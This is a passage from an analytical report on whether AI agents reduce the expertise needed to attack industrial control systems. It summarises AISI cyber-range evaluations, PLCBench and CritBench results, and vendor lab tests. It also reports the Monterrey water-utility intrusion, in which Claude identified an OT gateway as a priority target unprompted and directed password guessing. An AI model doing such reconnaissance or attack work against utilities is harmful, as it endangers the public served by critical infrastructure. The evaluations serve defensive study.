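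More recent evidence comes from *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky's industrial research team, ICS CERT. It describes a quarter with an unprecedented number of publications about targeted attacks on control systems. According to the report, many of the attempts "appear either timid, lazy, or clumsy".

Two attacks on Israeli targets show the extremes of attacker expertise. At a food producer, attackers made a refrigeration system destroy its own compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding it. Kaspersky ICS CERT says the attackers had a considerable understanding of how such systems work and where their safety is weak. ZionSiphon, malware aimed at desalination and water treatment plants, deleted itself before doing anything because of an error, and its developers had left the functions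 meant to cause damage unfinished.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* concludes from this contrast that domain knowledge is "the whole distance between those outcomes". Kaspersky's wording is more cautious, and the evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Researchers found ZionSiphon in an early state, which is a poor measure of what its developers might have finished. At the food producer, investigators know what broke, but they are inferring the intruder's understanding from the result. Someone who tampered with the controls more or less at random might also have wrecked a compressor, though less probably.

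The largest difficulty is that clumsy attacks are easier to discover. In the same quarter, researchers described fast16, malware from 2005 that subtly corrupted the results of explosion simulations in engineering software. Whoever wrote it evidently understood nuclear weapons research, and it stayed publicly unknown for about two decades. Kaspersky ICS CERT itself asks whether comparable tools are quietly in use now. If the best attackers stay hidden for that long, the attacks on record make attackers look less competent on average than they are.

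Evgeny Goncharov, who heads the team, has also said in Kaspersky's *The beginning of 2026 showed an increase in cyberattacks* that attackers are realising that targeting a company's industrial equipment "is not rocket science". He was explaining why factory shutdowns are so costly. His remark is consistent with the review if stopping a factory is easy but damaging it in a chosen way is still hard. The Lviv and Petro Rabigh attacks also suggest this difference.

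The Kaspersky team doubts that the barrier will last. It expects AI tools to close the gap between today's mass attackers and the specialists of the past, and thinks the day "is not far off". It cites as a warning sign an intrusion in Mexico in which AI pointed the attackers towards an industrial network, though they failed to get in. It also bases the prediction on its observation that industrial firms increasingly use public AI models to solve engineering problems, and so add to the information in those models. Kaspersky does not measure how much the models have gained this way.

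### Attackers who study control loops

Some attackers are acquiring the missing knowledge through ordinary espionage, which Dragos made the theme of its 2026 annual report, released on 17 February. Between March and July 2025, a group it calls KAMACITE, which it holds partly responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts of 2015 and 2016, surveyed industrial devices in the United States. The group looked for operator screens, motor drives, meters and remote gateways together. Finding the screen, drive and meter of one process helps an attacker learn how a command moves the equipment and how the operators would find out, whereas posting a slogan takes only a list of exposed screens. The SANS Institute describes the change as one from simple inventory to "genuine process comprehension".

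Other groups go after site knowledge directly. According to Dragos, one called AZURITE targets engineering workstations and takes alarm data and configuration files that would be useful only for disrupting operations. Another, PYROXENE, runs multi-year campaigns in which its members pose as recruiters on LinkedIn to approach plant operations staff. These staff know things that the plant's drawings omit, such as which alarms operators ignore.

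In the full report, quoted by TechTarget, Dragos overstates the case by calling this the removal of "the last practical barrier" between access and physical consequences. Stolen files give attackers knowledge of a site but no chance to test an attack on it. The Triton team had its software running on the safety controller itself and still misjudged how it would behave. A group that has copied an alarm list may also have no one who can interpret it.

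The findings suggest that the expertise barrier is not permanent. A patient organisation can overcome it gradually, without AI, by stealing drawings, befriending operators and buying access from specialists. The barrier mostly delays such groups. It has been a much better defence against people who can't spend years on one target.

Waterfall Security Solutions, another company that sells industrial security, counted only 57 cyberattacks with physical consequences worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget. The low count could mean that few groups can cause such damage, or that several can but have not yet been ordered to. Dragos leans towards the second explanation, as its researchers believe the teams mapping control loops "are being told to prepare to act".

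## What AI agents have done in industrial control tests

If a shortage of expertise has been protecting industrial sites, an AI agent that supplies this expertise should be able to carry out attacks in a laboratory that few people can carry out in the field. Several groups tested versions of this idea in 2026. Some started their agents inside an office network and others connected them directly to a controller, so the tests measure different parts of the expertise an attack requires. None of the tests covers a whole attack on a working plant.

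### AISI's Cooling Tower range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, uses cyber ranges to find out whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. Cyber ranges are simulated networks for practising or measuring attacks. A real intrusion can take dozens of steps on many machines, and puzzles that test one skill at a time don't show whether a model can link those steps together. In AISI's Cooling Tower range, which focuses on OT, the agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

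In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model got stuck in the IT part of the range, so its failure did not necessarily mean it was bad at attacking OT. It had just become the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It finished that range in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The model clearly had considerable general intrusion skill, but the Cooling Tower test provided almost no evidence about its knowledge of industrial equipment.

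By May, a later version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this was a newer snapshot of the same model, so ability can increase greatly without a new product. The April result was out of date within a few weeks, and it had not proved that a lack of industrial knowledge was holding AI back.

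The three successful attempts must have included the industrial part of the range, so they are evidence of some skill with industrial equipment as well as office networks. AISI did not report where the other seven attempts stopped, so it is unclear whether the IT or the OT part was harder. The conditions also favored the agent, because the range had no defensive software and actions that would have set off alarms in a real network carried no penalty.

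### Zero Energy, a hardened office network

AISI wrote in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. It then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest so far. Despite its name, Zero Energy has no industrial process to attack. It is an IT range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The test still matters to plant owners because intruders often reach the control network through the office network.

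AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range. SpecterOps, an American security company, helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The fictional company administers its corporate, management and research systems separately, and protective software runs on its computers. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI planted none in this one. Each agent started with a connection to the network but no account on it, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems.

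AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved the Zero Energy range in every completed run. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

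AISI observed the models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test those hypotheses and building their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. An agent that works this way could also investigate an unfamiliar controller. Zero Energy did not test that, so it measures only general intrusion skill.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists AISI's many caveats about the results. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what the public versions would do. The protective software ran automatically, but no people or AI systems responded to its warnings. AISI had disabled one of the operating system's security features because it did not work well in a simulation, and the machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's premises, which is unusual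 for an office today. Running on the premises is less of a difference for a control network, since plants keep much of their control equipment on site.

The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines at the network's outer edge. AISI had intended that step to be necessary. The results therefore show what capable agents can do with one wrong setting, like the one that exposed the smaller Polish heating plant, but not that they could have penetrated the network as designed.

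The median cost of $168 matters as much as the success rate, because it is less than a skilled penetration tester would charge for a day and an attacker can run many agents at once. Zero Energy is much smaller than a power company's network, so the 15 hours can't be compared with the months that intruders spent inside the Ukrainian companies. The result led the NCSC to urge organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

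### PLCBench: from a reachable controller to a physical effect

In PLCBench, published in August 2026, Zhou and colleagues left out the office network and started every run with the PLC already reachable. At the small waterworks, an intruder who had found the contractor's mobile modem and could send messages to the dosing PLC would be in this position. The researchers asked whether an agent starting there could learn enough about the controller and the process to cause a harmful condition and keep it going.

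The tests used four physical, commercial PLCs, made by Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi. Each PLC ran real control programs and was connected in turn to software simulations of four processes: a single tank, a heater, a tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a system of four linked tanks.

The five models tested were GPT 5.5 from OpenAI, Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.7. Each model tried all 16 pairings of PLC and process three times, for a total of 240 runs across the five models. A run ended when the agent stopped or when it reached the limit of an hour or 100 actions.

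The agent received the PLC's network address, a short description of the process, the harmful goal, general programming tools and a limited view of what the process was doing. It did not receive the control program, a map of the values in the controller's memory or instructions for reaching the goal, and it had to work out how to communicate with the controller. The researchers told the agent that the goal was achievable and not to give up early, which is more encouragement than a real intruder gets.

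The researchers took precautions that make the results unusually trustworthy. Before the measured runs, they left each pairing alone for an hour to check that it stayed stable, then used a script that the agents never saw to confirm that the harmful condition was possible. They scored each run from independent recordings of the network traffic and the simulated process, and disregarded the agent's own claims about what it had achieved.

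### Where the 240 runs stopped

The scoring divided each run into six stages. In the table below, the separate figures for GPT 5.5 and for the other models are sums of the paper's counts for each model, controller and process.

| Stage reached | All runs (240) | GPT 5.5 (48) | Other four models (192) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the PLC's network service | 191 | 43 | 148 |
| Read valid data from the PLC | 142 | 40 | 102 |
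| Changed a value in the PLC | 141 | 40 | 101 |
| Changed a value that the process uses | 137 | 40 | 97 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 | 40 | 75 |
| Held the harmful goal for 30 seconds | 75 | 38 | 37 |

In 98 runs the agent never obtained a valid reading. Of these, 49 stopped before it had identified the PLC's service, and 49 stopped after it had identified the service but before it could read anything. In five more runs the agent obtained a reading but made no relevant change. It changed nothing in one of them, and in the other four it changed only values that the process did not use.

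A further 62 runs changed something relevant without a lasting effect. In 22 of them the process never stayed abnormal for five seconds, and in the other 40 it did, but the agent could not hold the full goal for 30 seconds. The remaining 75 runs succeeded. The total is 240 runs (98 + 5 + 62 + 75), and the detailed counts for the four controllers give the same totals. The paper's abstract omits the group of five, so its figures add up to 235.

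In most of the 98 early failures, the agents did not understand the particular equipment. Agents read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 runs and from the Schneider controller in 58, but from the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers in only 12 runs each. They always found the service on the Beckhoff but usually couldn't use it, and they usually didn't find it on the Mitsubishi. Each type of interface appeared on only one controller, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the protocol from that of the device or of the software available for communicating with it. The results therefore do not rank the manufacturers' security.

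Unfamiliar equipment slowed the agents down, but a supplementary test suggests this obstacle could easily disappear. Zhou and colleagues replaced the four controllers with a software PLC that used a single common interface. In all 60 runs, the agents changed a value that the process used, compared with 137 of 240 runs on the real controllers. They reached the harmful goal in 30 of the 60 runs. The researchers advise treating unfamiliar equipment as "friction rather than a durable security boundary".

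The 62 later failures are closer to failures of what Green, Krotofil and Abbasi called process comprehension. The agents changed a relevant value, but the control program corrected it, a protective function intervened, or the agent couldn't coordinate several changes at once. This happened more often with more complicated processes. Among runs that had changed a relevant value, agents reached the goal in 25 of 34 with the single tank but only 11 of 33 with the four linked tanks, where they had to overfill one tank while keeping another within a normal range.

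Agents succeeded more often when they had more information about the process. In 90 matched runs on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, showing the agents additional measurements and the state of the control loop raised the number of runs that reached the goal from 38 to 57, although the agents learned nothing new about how the controller stored its values. An intruder who could see the operators' screens would probably have a similar advantage.

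### General skill and process understanding

Success rates differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. GPT 5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 15, Kimi K2.7 in 9, Sonnet 5 in 8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 5. GPT 5.5 reached the goal in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value, compared with 37 of 97 for the other four models together. Those four models therefore account for 60 of the 62 runs in which an agent made a relevant change but failed to turn it into a lasting effect.

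Both the equipment and the process were serious obstacles for four of the five models. The process was hardly an obstacle for GPT 5.5, although specialists usually consider it the hardest part of an attack. Eight of GPT 5.5's ten failures came before it had read anything from the PLC. It reached the goal at least once in all 16 pairings but succeeded on all three tries in only nine.

These tests don't show whether GPT 5.5 understood the processes as an engineer does, because the scoring recorded which values an agent changed and what the process did, but not whether the agent knew why. An agent can succeed by changing a value, watching the tank and trying again. This works well in a simulation that responds quickly enough for the researchers' own script to reach each goal in under six minutes. It works less well at a plant where an effect takes hours to appear and two operators can see every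 odd reading in the meantime.

The harm was also modest. Zhou and colleagues defined it as crossing a threshold for 30 seconds, so a simulated tank could count as harmed at 86 percent full, without flooding anything. The protective functions were part of the PLC's own program, so the agents did not have to defeat a separate safety system. Some of the harmful conditions began just short of the point at which those functions intervened. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study damage to equipment, effects on a whole plant or the response of operators.

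In other respects the test was harder than a real attack. Each run was limited to 100 actions. Of the 48 runs that found the Beckhoff controller's service but never read from it, 40 reached that limit, so some might have succeeded with more actions. The rules also barred the agents from altering the control program, something the attackers did in the American campaign of spring 2026. A refusal to take part counted as a failure, so the gaps between models could partly reflect how often each one refused.

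### CritBench: documents, recordings and live devices

Site knowledge can also come from files. In *CritBench*, released in April 2026, Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer tested whether models could handle the equipment of digital substations, where protective relays and circuit breakers exchange messages over a network. They released the work because most earlier tests of AI hacking involved only ordinary IT.

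The 81 tasks give agents three kinds of starting material. In 30 tasks the agent receives configuration files from real substation hardware and answers questions about them, such as how many overcurrent functions a relay has. In another 30 it examines recordings of network traffic. In the remaining 21 it can communicate with a live device emulated in software, and some of these tasks require it to change the device's state.

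The researchers ran five models with and without a set of specialised tools that handle the substation protocols for the agent.

| Model | Files, without tools | Recordings, without tools | Live device, without tools | Live device, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 95.7% | 85.0% | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 82.4% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 86.4% | 75.0% | 31.2% | 82.6% |
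| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 46.7% | 23.3% | 39.9% | 57.2% |

All the models except GPT-5 nano read the files well even without help. This ability could help groups such as AZURITE interpret the engineering files they steal. The median GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents. But many of the questions require the agent only to count or locate something. An agent that correctly lists a substation's relays still has much more to work out before it can plan a blackout.

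On the live device, tools mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen3.5 with tools did far better than GPT-5.1 without them. Someone who understood the protocols had to write the tools, but any agent can then use them. So even if models stop improving, one specialist who shares software can remove part of the expertise barrier, the need to know how industrial equipment communicates.

No electricity flowed in the test, so these results do not demonstrate a physical effect. An agent succeeded on a live task if the emulated device recorded the intended change. Keppler and colleagues warn that emulation cannot replace research on the manufacturers' own firmware. Success here roughly corresponds to the PLCBench stage of changing a value that the process uses, which agents also almost always managed in PLCBench when the interface was a common one. The two tests' results are therefore more similar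 than their headline figures.

### Experiments by security companies

Booz Allen Hamilton's test, reported in October 2026, covered more of an attack. The consultancy tested AI models in its own isolated OT laboratory, which contains physical equipment, and the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one measurement, they went from a compromised perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). The models were unfamiliar with the systems and adapted when something blocked their way. *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes* (Daws, 2026) also reports that they manipulated physical equipment.

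The test measured general intrusion skill, knowledge of industrial equipment, and the ability to learn an unknown site by exploring it. That combination is closer to a real attack than anything in PLCBench or CritBench. However, timing started inside the perimeter, so the 16 minutes excludes the time needed to break in. Because the agents got a perfect score, the test also can't show where their ability ends. Moving a piece of equipment is a physical effect but not necessarily a harmful one, and it is easier than holding a process in a dangerous state.

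Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the result. Its *Cyber-Physical Defense Operations* promotes the company's security monitoring for industrial systems and a platform for testing them. The AISI and PLCBench findings make the result believable, but the commercial interest is a reason to give a dramatic time from one laboratory less weight than 240 runs with published failures.

The security company Forescout had more trouble when it used AI in an experiment on a controller made by the German company WAGO. People had to guide the AI heavily, and the experiment ruined a device. The AI was assisting experts more than replacing them, so the result is weak evidence of what a beginner could do with it. An attacker who rehearses on real hardware may have to buy several controllers in case some are ruined. Making the same mistake in a live plant would disable a controller earlier than planned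 and alert its owner.

At the S4x26 industrial security conference, the malware analyst Jimmy Wylie discussed an attempt to recreate FrostyGoop, the malware used in the Lviv heating attack, with AI help. This kind of exercise tests whether AI can supply the programming and the knowledge of industrial equipment needed to build an attacker's tool. It cannot test knowledge of a specific site, because even a perfect copy of FrostyGoop would not show which controllers at a particular heating company are worth attacking.

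### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these tests comes from where they begin and end. Zero Energy ends with control of office systems, and PLCBench begins with a connection to a PLC. Multiplying their success rates would not give the success rate of a complete attack, because the models and networks were different and neither test includes moving from the office network to the controller. Cooling Tower and the Booz Allen laboratory come closest to including that step. Agents succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower and at everything in the Booz Allen laboratory. That difference probably reflects the difficulty of the networks and the months between the tests as much as anything about industrial security.

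Results depend heavily on how recent the model is. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could reliably complete, measured by the time an expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Its estimate three months earlier had been eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then outperformed the faster trend. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any run, but its successor solved it in every run that was completed. None of the models that solved Zero Energy were tested on PLCBench or CritBench, so the published figures for controllers probably understate what the best current models can do.

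The agents also processed very different amounts of text, measured in fragments called tokens. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, while GPT-5.1's median run in CritBench used 17,400, roughly four thousand times fewer. CritBench's tasks were far smaller, but in tests on AISI's ranges, Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens. A failure under a tight limit is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

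One comparison suggests that the industrial part of an attack may not be the hardest for AI agents, although it usually is for people. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, a 32-step intrusion into an undefended corporate network, in 3 of 10 attempts. In PLCBench, the same model caused a lasting effect in 38 of 48 runs. The tests aren't equivalent, since the longer intrusion offers many more chances to fail than an attack on a single controller. Still, an owner should not assume that an agent will find the industrial part hardest.

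Every laboratory result also depends on the agent's mistakes having no consequences. Zhou and colleagues restored the controller and the process after each run, and in Zero Energy nobody was watching for warnings. At Petro Rabigh, by contrast, the attackers' errors exposed them. None of these tests shows how often an agent's errors would expose it.

The tests may also understate the danger because most of them left the agent to work alone. Zorz notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, and that a person steering the agent might have improved the results. Someone with industrial experience could get an agent past an unfamiliar controller, or stop it from wasting its remaining actions on a bad idea. Models can also help defenders. Anthropic reports that, in a project with an American national laboratory, its model cut the time needed to emulate an attack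 on a water plant from weeks to three hours.

Agents used trial and error in nearly all their successes against live targets. None of these tests required an agent to plan a physical attack from documents alone and carry it out without feedback, as the makers of Stuxnet had to do at Natanz.

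## What attackers have done with AI against industrial sites

Attackers hide their methods, and only a few published cases describe how they have used AI against industrial sites. The fullest account concerns a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where a commercial AI model pointed an intruder towards the control systems, which the intruder tried and failed to enter.

### The Monterrey intrusion, January 2026

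The utility, Servicios de Agua y Drenaje de Monterrey, serves about five million people, according to Expert Insights' *Anthropic’s Claude Helped Adversary Map OT Path During Mexican Water Utility Breach* (2026). An attacker broke into its office network in January 2026, during a campaign against Mexican government organisations that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. They asked Dragos to help with the part about the water utility. Gambit published its findings in April. Dragos published its own on 6 May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

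Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 files, most of them scripts written by AI. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and build the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude's main tool grew to 17,000 lines of code in 49 modules, all of it based on publicly known techniques, according to Dragos. When something failed, Claude revised the tool and the attacker could use it again within hours, whereas this kind of development had usually taken days or weeks.

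The attacker told Claude to explore the utility's office network and gather information, but did not ask it to look for operational technology (OT), according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Claude still identified a server that passed data between the control systems and the office and had a web page for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. It recognised the server as a gateway towards OT, rated it valuable because of its connection to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

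A single password protected the gateway. Claude studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and directed two rounds of automated guessing. Every guess was wrong, and the attacker went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had reached any control system or been able to observe the plant. Nobody has identified the attacker, who consistently used Spanish and had no known link to any state or criminal group.

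### What the model supplied, and what it did not

A thief who breaks into the office of the small waterworks for customer records, and finds a server running an unfamiliar product, would probably ignore it. A search engine would show that the product connects to pumps and valves, but only someone who already suspected that it mattered would bother to search. At Monterrey, Claude pointed out that such a product might matter and also identified what it did.

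This was a small part of the industrial knowledge that most intruders lack. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* states, "The adversary had no meaningful OT knowledge. The AI provided it." Dragos considers this important because far more attackers specialise in office networks than in industrial ones. Many of them must already have passed a gateway like this one without recognising it.

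Dragos also reports that the model identified the gateway within hours of the intrusion into the office network. It says a person would normally take considerably longer to map such a network and choose targets, but gives no figure. The reported speed is a reason not to count on an intruder moving slowly through a segmented network.

Claude failed to get through the boundary because it couldn't guess a password. A changed password had also protected an operator screen in the Polish attacks a month earlier. Claude contributed nothing new to industrial attacks. The attacker never got past the login page, so it is unknown whether Claude would have known what to do with the pumps, which is the hardest part of an attack.

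Some commentators claimed more than this evidence supports. Ari Ben Am of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that attackers "no longer need specialized operational technology and industrial control system knowledge". At Monterrey, an attacker without that knowledge found a possible entry point but failed to get through it.

The attacker was also experienced at ordinary hacking. Cybersecurity Dive reports Gambit's finding that the campaign's organisers broke into several of their victims by hand. Claude therefore added some industrial knowledge to the attacker's existing intrusion skills. A person directed Claude by setting its tasks and responding to its results. Dragos writes that it does not yet see AI carrying out attacks on industrial systems by itself.

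### The August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), published on 19 August 2026, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA say that attackers are using AI-written scripts to study Siemens controllers in the United States and develop ways to attack them. This is the American government's strongest public statement on attackers' use of AI against industrial sites. The attackers disguise the scripts as legitimate monitoring tools. They find exposed controllers through public internet scanning services, then exploit known software flaws and default or weak passwords. The targeted product ranges include some controllers built for safety functions.

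The sectors most affected are manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial buildings. The agencies call the threat active, but their advisory describes reconnaissance and preparation and reports no disrupted plant. The agencies assess that the attackers are probably testing their methods on particular controller models and learning about the sites so that they can cause disruption later.

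The agencies say the attackers have been reading and writing data on controllers, possibly to test their capabilities. Assante and Lee thought attackers might have to buy equipment for such tests. If some of these controllers were in service, the attackers may instead have been using them for tests without their owners' knowledge.

The agencies judge that AI-generated scripts are "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop working tools against industrial systems. They give no measurements, such as how long a script took to write or how much its author knew. They also say the attackers combined AI with free software that already handles communication with the controllers, so some of the reduction in expertise comes from that software, which programmers published for ordinary engineering.

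The advisory does not name the attackers or any victim, give the number of controllers they reached, or explain how the agencies know that AI wrote the scripts. Intelligence agencies often withhold such details to protect their sources, and the evidence for this advisory may be much stronger than what was published. But outsiders can't check it, so they have to rely on the agencies' judgement on the claim about AI.

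### Siemens's response

Siemens was less alarmed than the agencies. A spokesperson said that the company had "not identified increased attack levels or unknown vulnerabilities" in its industrial products, according to TechCentral.ie's *AI-backed campaign targets vulnerable Siemens S7 devices* (2026), a reprint of a Cybersecurity Dive article. The company said that attackers were using new techniques against possible misconfigurations, which it had already described in July. Siemens's own bulletin calls the danger a "potential active threat", while the agencies left out the word "potential".

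The manufacturer's statement about vulnerabilities agrees with the advisory, which describes attacks on known flaws and poor settings, though the manufacturer has an obvious reason to reassure its customers. A script written by AI can be dangerous using only known flaws if thousands of controllers still have them.

The statement about attack levels is harder to interpret because Siemens doesn't run its customers' plants and may not hear about someone quietly reading data from a controller at a small utility. In the same bulletin, the company did report "an intensification of threat activities" across OT generally. Jon Braley, who directs threat intelligence for two American industry groups that share security information, had not heard from members about any specific attacks either, though they may have been attacked without noticing. One of his groups represents food and agriculture, which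 is among the sectors the agencies listed.

### How far Dragos and the agencies disagree

Dragos wrote in May that current AI models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities", though they make OT more visible to attackers who are already inside an office network. Three months later, the five agencies said that AI was dramatically lowering the expertise needed to attack industrial controllers. The two conclusions differ largely because Dragos was assessing whether AI provides new capabilities, while the agencies were assessing how much expertise an attacker needs.

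Dragos is mainly asking whether AI lets attackers do anything that experts couldn't do before, while the agencies are asking how much time and skill an attacker needs to do what experts could already do. AI could greatly reduce the skill required without producing any new techniques, and a plant that has relied on the scarcity of experts would still lose protection. Dragos accepts that attackers need less knowledge of OT as models get better at interpreting industrial software and protocols.

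Other specialists hold positions between the two. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), Markus Mueller of the industrial security company Nozomi Networks says attackers might once have had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it successfully. The experts Sabin interviewed thought AI was shortening that work without fundamentally changing how attackers get in. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing centre, took a similar view of Monterrey in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, which concludes that AI is enlarging the pool of people able to target OT, but that AI-enabled attacks are "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated".

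Disagreement remains over the phrase "OT-specific". At Monterrey, Claude attacked a login page and never sent anything to a controller. The scripts in the August advisory can read and change a controller's memory and program. Writing them takes knowledge of industrial equipment, even if engineers have had that knowledge for years. If the agencies are right that AI supplied that knowledge, AI is doing more than making OT visible to attackers.

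The dates may explain part of this. Dragos made its assessment in May, based largely on an intrusion from January, and models improved quickly over the following months. The two also have different sources. Dragos learns about attacks through its customers and investigations, while the NSA can collect intelligence on attackers before they reach a victim. An attacker who is still preparing would be more likely to appear in the agencies' evidence than in Dragos's.

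The agencies' claim about the direction of change is credible because models had shown related abilities in laboratory tests, but they have published nothing to support the word "dramatically". Dragos's statement fairly describes the intrusion the company investigated, but it isn't a reliable forecast. Neither source shows that AI has given an attacker the understanding of an industrial process needed to cause physical harm deliberately.

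### Later cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has described another group of attackers in Latin America who used AI. Investigating their break-in at a Mexican transport organisation in April 2026, Unit 42 found that the same campaign had affected government ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers had trouble collecting the data they wanted and tried a series of numbered scripts, each correcting the last. Unit 42 concluded that the corrections came from language models.

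Unit 42 discusses Gambit's findings as background to the same activity, so one of the Mexican water utilities in its report may be Monterrey's. The report describes data theft and mentions no attempt on control equipment. It does show that attackers interested in water utilities kept using commercial models for months after researchers had exposed the practice.

Unit 42 worked with Siemens' security team to study CyberAv3ngers, the Iranian-linked group behind the 2023 attack at Aliquippa. *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), which Unit 42 published on 30 November, says that the group has progressed from defacing operator screens to manipulating safety controls at water and energy organisations in the United States and Britain. It also links the group to the controller attacks that the FBI and CISA described in April, a connection the two agencies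 had not made.

CyberAv3ngers spent 18 months assembling and rotating rented servers equipped with commercial engineering software, and it needed no custom malware, according to IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) counts more than 65 machines, including one that the group had controlled since January 2024. Between March and June 2026, the number of industrial product families that one server could work with grew by one each month.

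Two years of practice with the manufacturers' own software could account for the group's progress since Aliquippa, even without AI. AI may also have helped, but a group's growing skill is poor evidence of where that skill came from.

A British power plant shut down for four days in the summer of 2026, and The Telegraph blamed Iranian-backed hackers. Sabin recounts the incident in an article about AI and infrastructure, but the article contains no evidence that the attackers used AI at the plant. The type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. No one has publicly shown that AI played a part in that summer's attacks on American waterworks either.

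### Why the field evidence is thin

Investigators can't tell from a script alone whether a person or an AI wrote it. Unusual file names or a rapid series of small corrections may suggest AI, but a hurried programmer may leave similar traces. In the Latin American case, Unit 42 had better evidence because the attackers had left a chat interface for language models open to the internet on one of their servers. At Monterrey, investigators had the recovered files. Both cases came to light partly through material that a more careful attacker would have protected. A disciplined state group could use AI just as heavily without leaving evidence for researchers to find.

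The companies that run AI models have some of the missing evidence because they can examine how customers use their services. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that a state-linked espionage campaign had used its model in September 2025. But each company decides what to publish, and none can see what attackers do with freely downloadable models that they run on their own computers.

Even with proof that an attacker used AI, it would still be uncertain how much the AI contributed. In the Monterrey intrusion, for example, the attacker might have noticed the gateway a week later without Claude, or might never have noticed it, and nobody can rerun the intrusion to find out.

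Victims have little reason to share information about attacks. A utility that admits to an intrusion may alarm its customers and attract other attackers, and a small utility may have no records to share. The public account of the Monterrey intrusion relies on files that outside researchers recovered. The size of the campaign is also unclear. Dragos counts 11 government organisations besides the utility, while Cybersecurity Dive, citing Gambit, gives nine agencies.

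The organisations that do publish have their own interests. The agencies want owners to act quickly, which favours strong wording. Dragos sells software that monitors industrial networks, and it concludes from Monterrey that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that plants need better detection. That may well be good advice, but a preventive measure, a password, kept the attacker out at Monterrey. Dragos deserves some credit for not calling the incident an AI attack on a city's water supply, since a company in its business could have profited from doing so.

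Because of these gaps, investigators may blame AI for work that people did, or miss its role when an attacker uses it carefully. If Gambit had not recovered the files from the Mexican campaign, the only evidence of the attempt on the Monterrey gateway might have been a list of failed logins, which would not have shown that a language model had chosen the target.

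## Which defences weaken if expertise becomes cheap

The owner of the small waterworks has to decide how to protect it now, without waiting for investigators to establish how much AI has helped attackers. Some of the plant's defences would work equally well if every intruder were a control engineer. The argument for worrying about the others runs as follows:

1. A given defence works today partly because few attackers have the skill to defeat it.
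2. AI agents supply that skill.
3. Nothing else stops the attackers who become able.
4. So the defence weakens.

The claim that nothing else stops the newly able attackers is stronger than the conclusion requires. If half of them have no interest in waterworks and AI developers block half of the rest, a quarter still get further than they could before. An objection that only reduces the number of attackers makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

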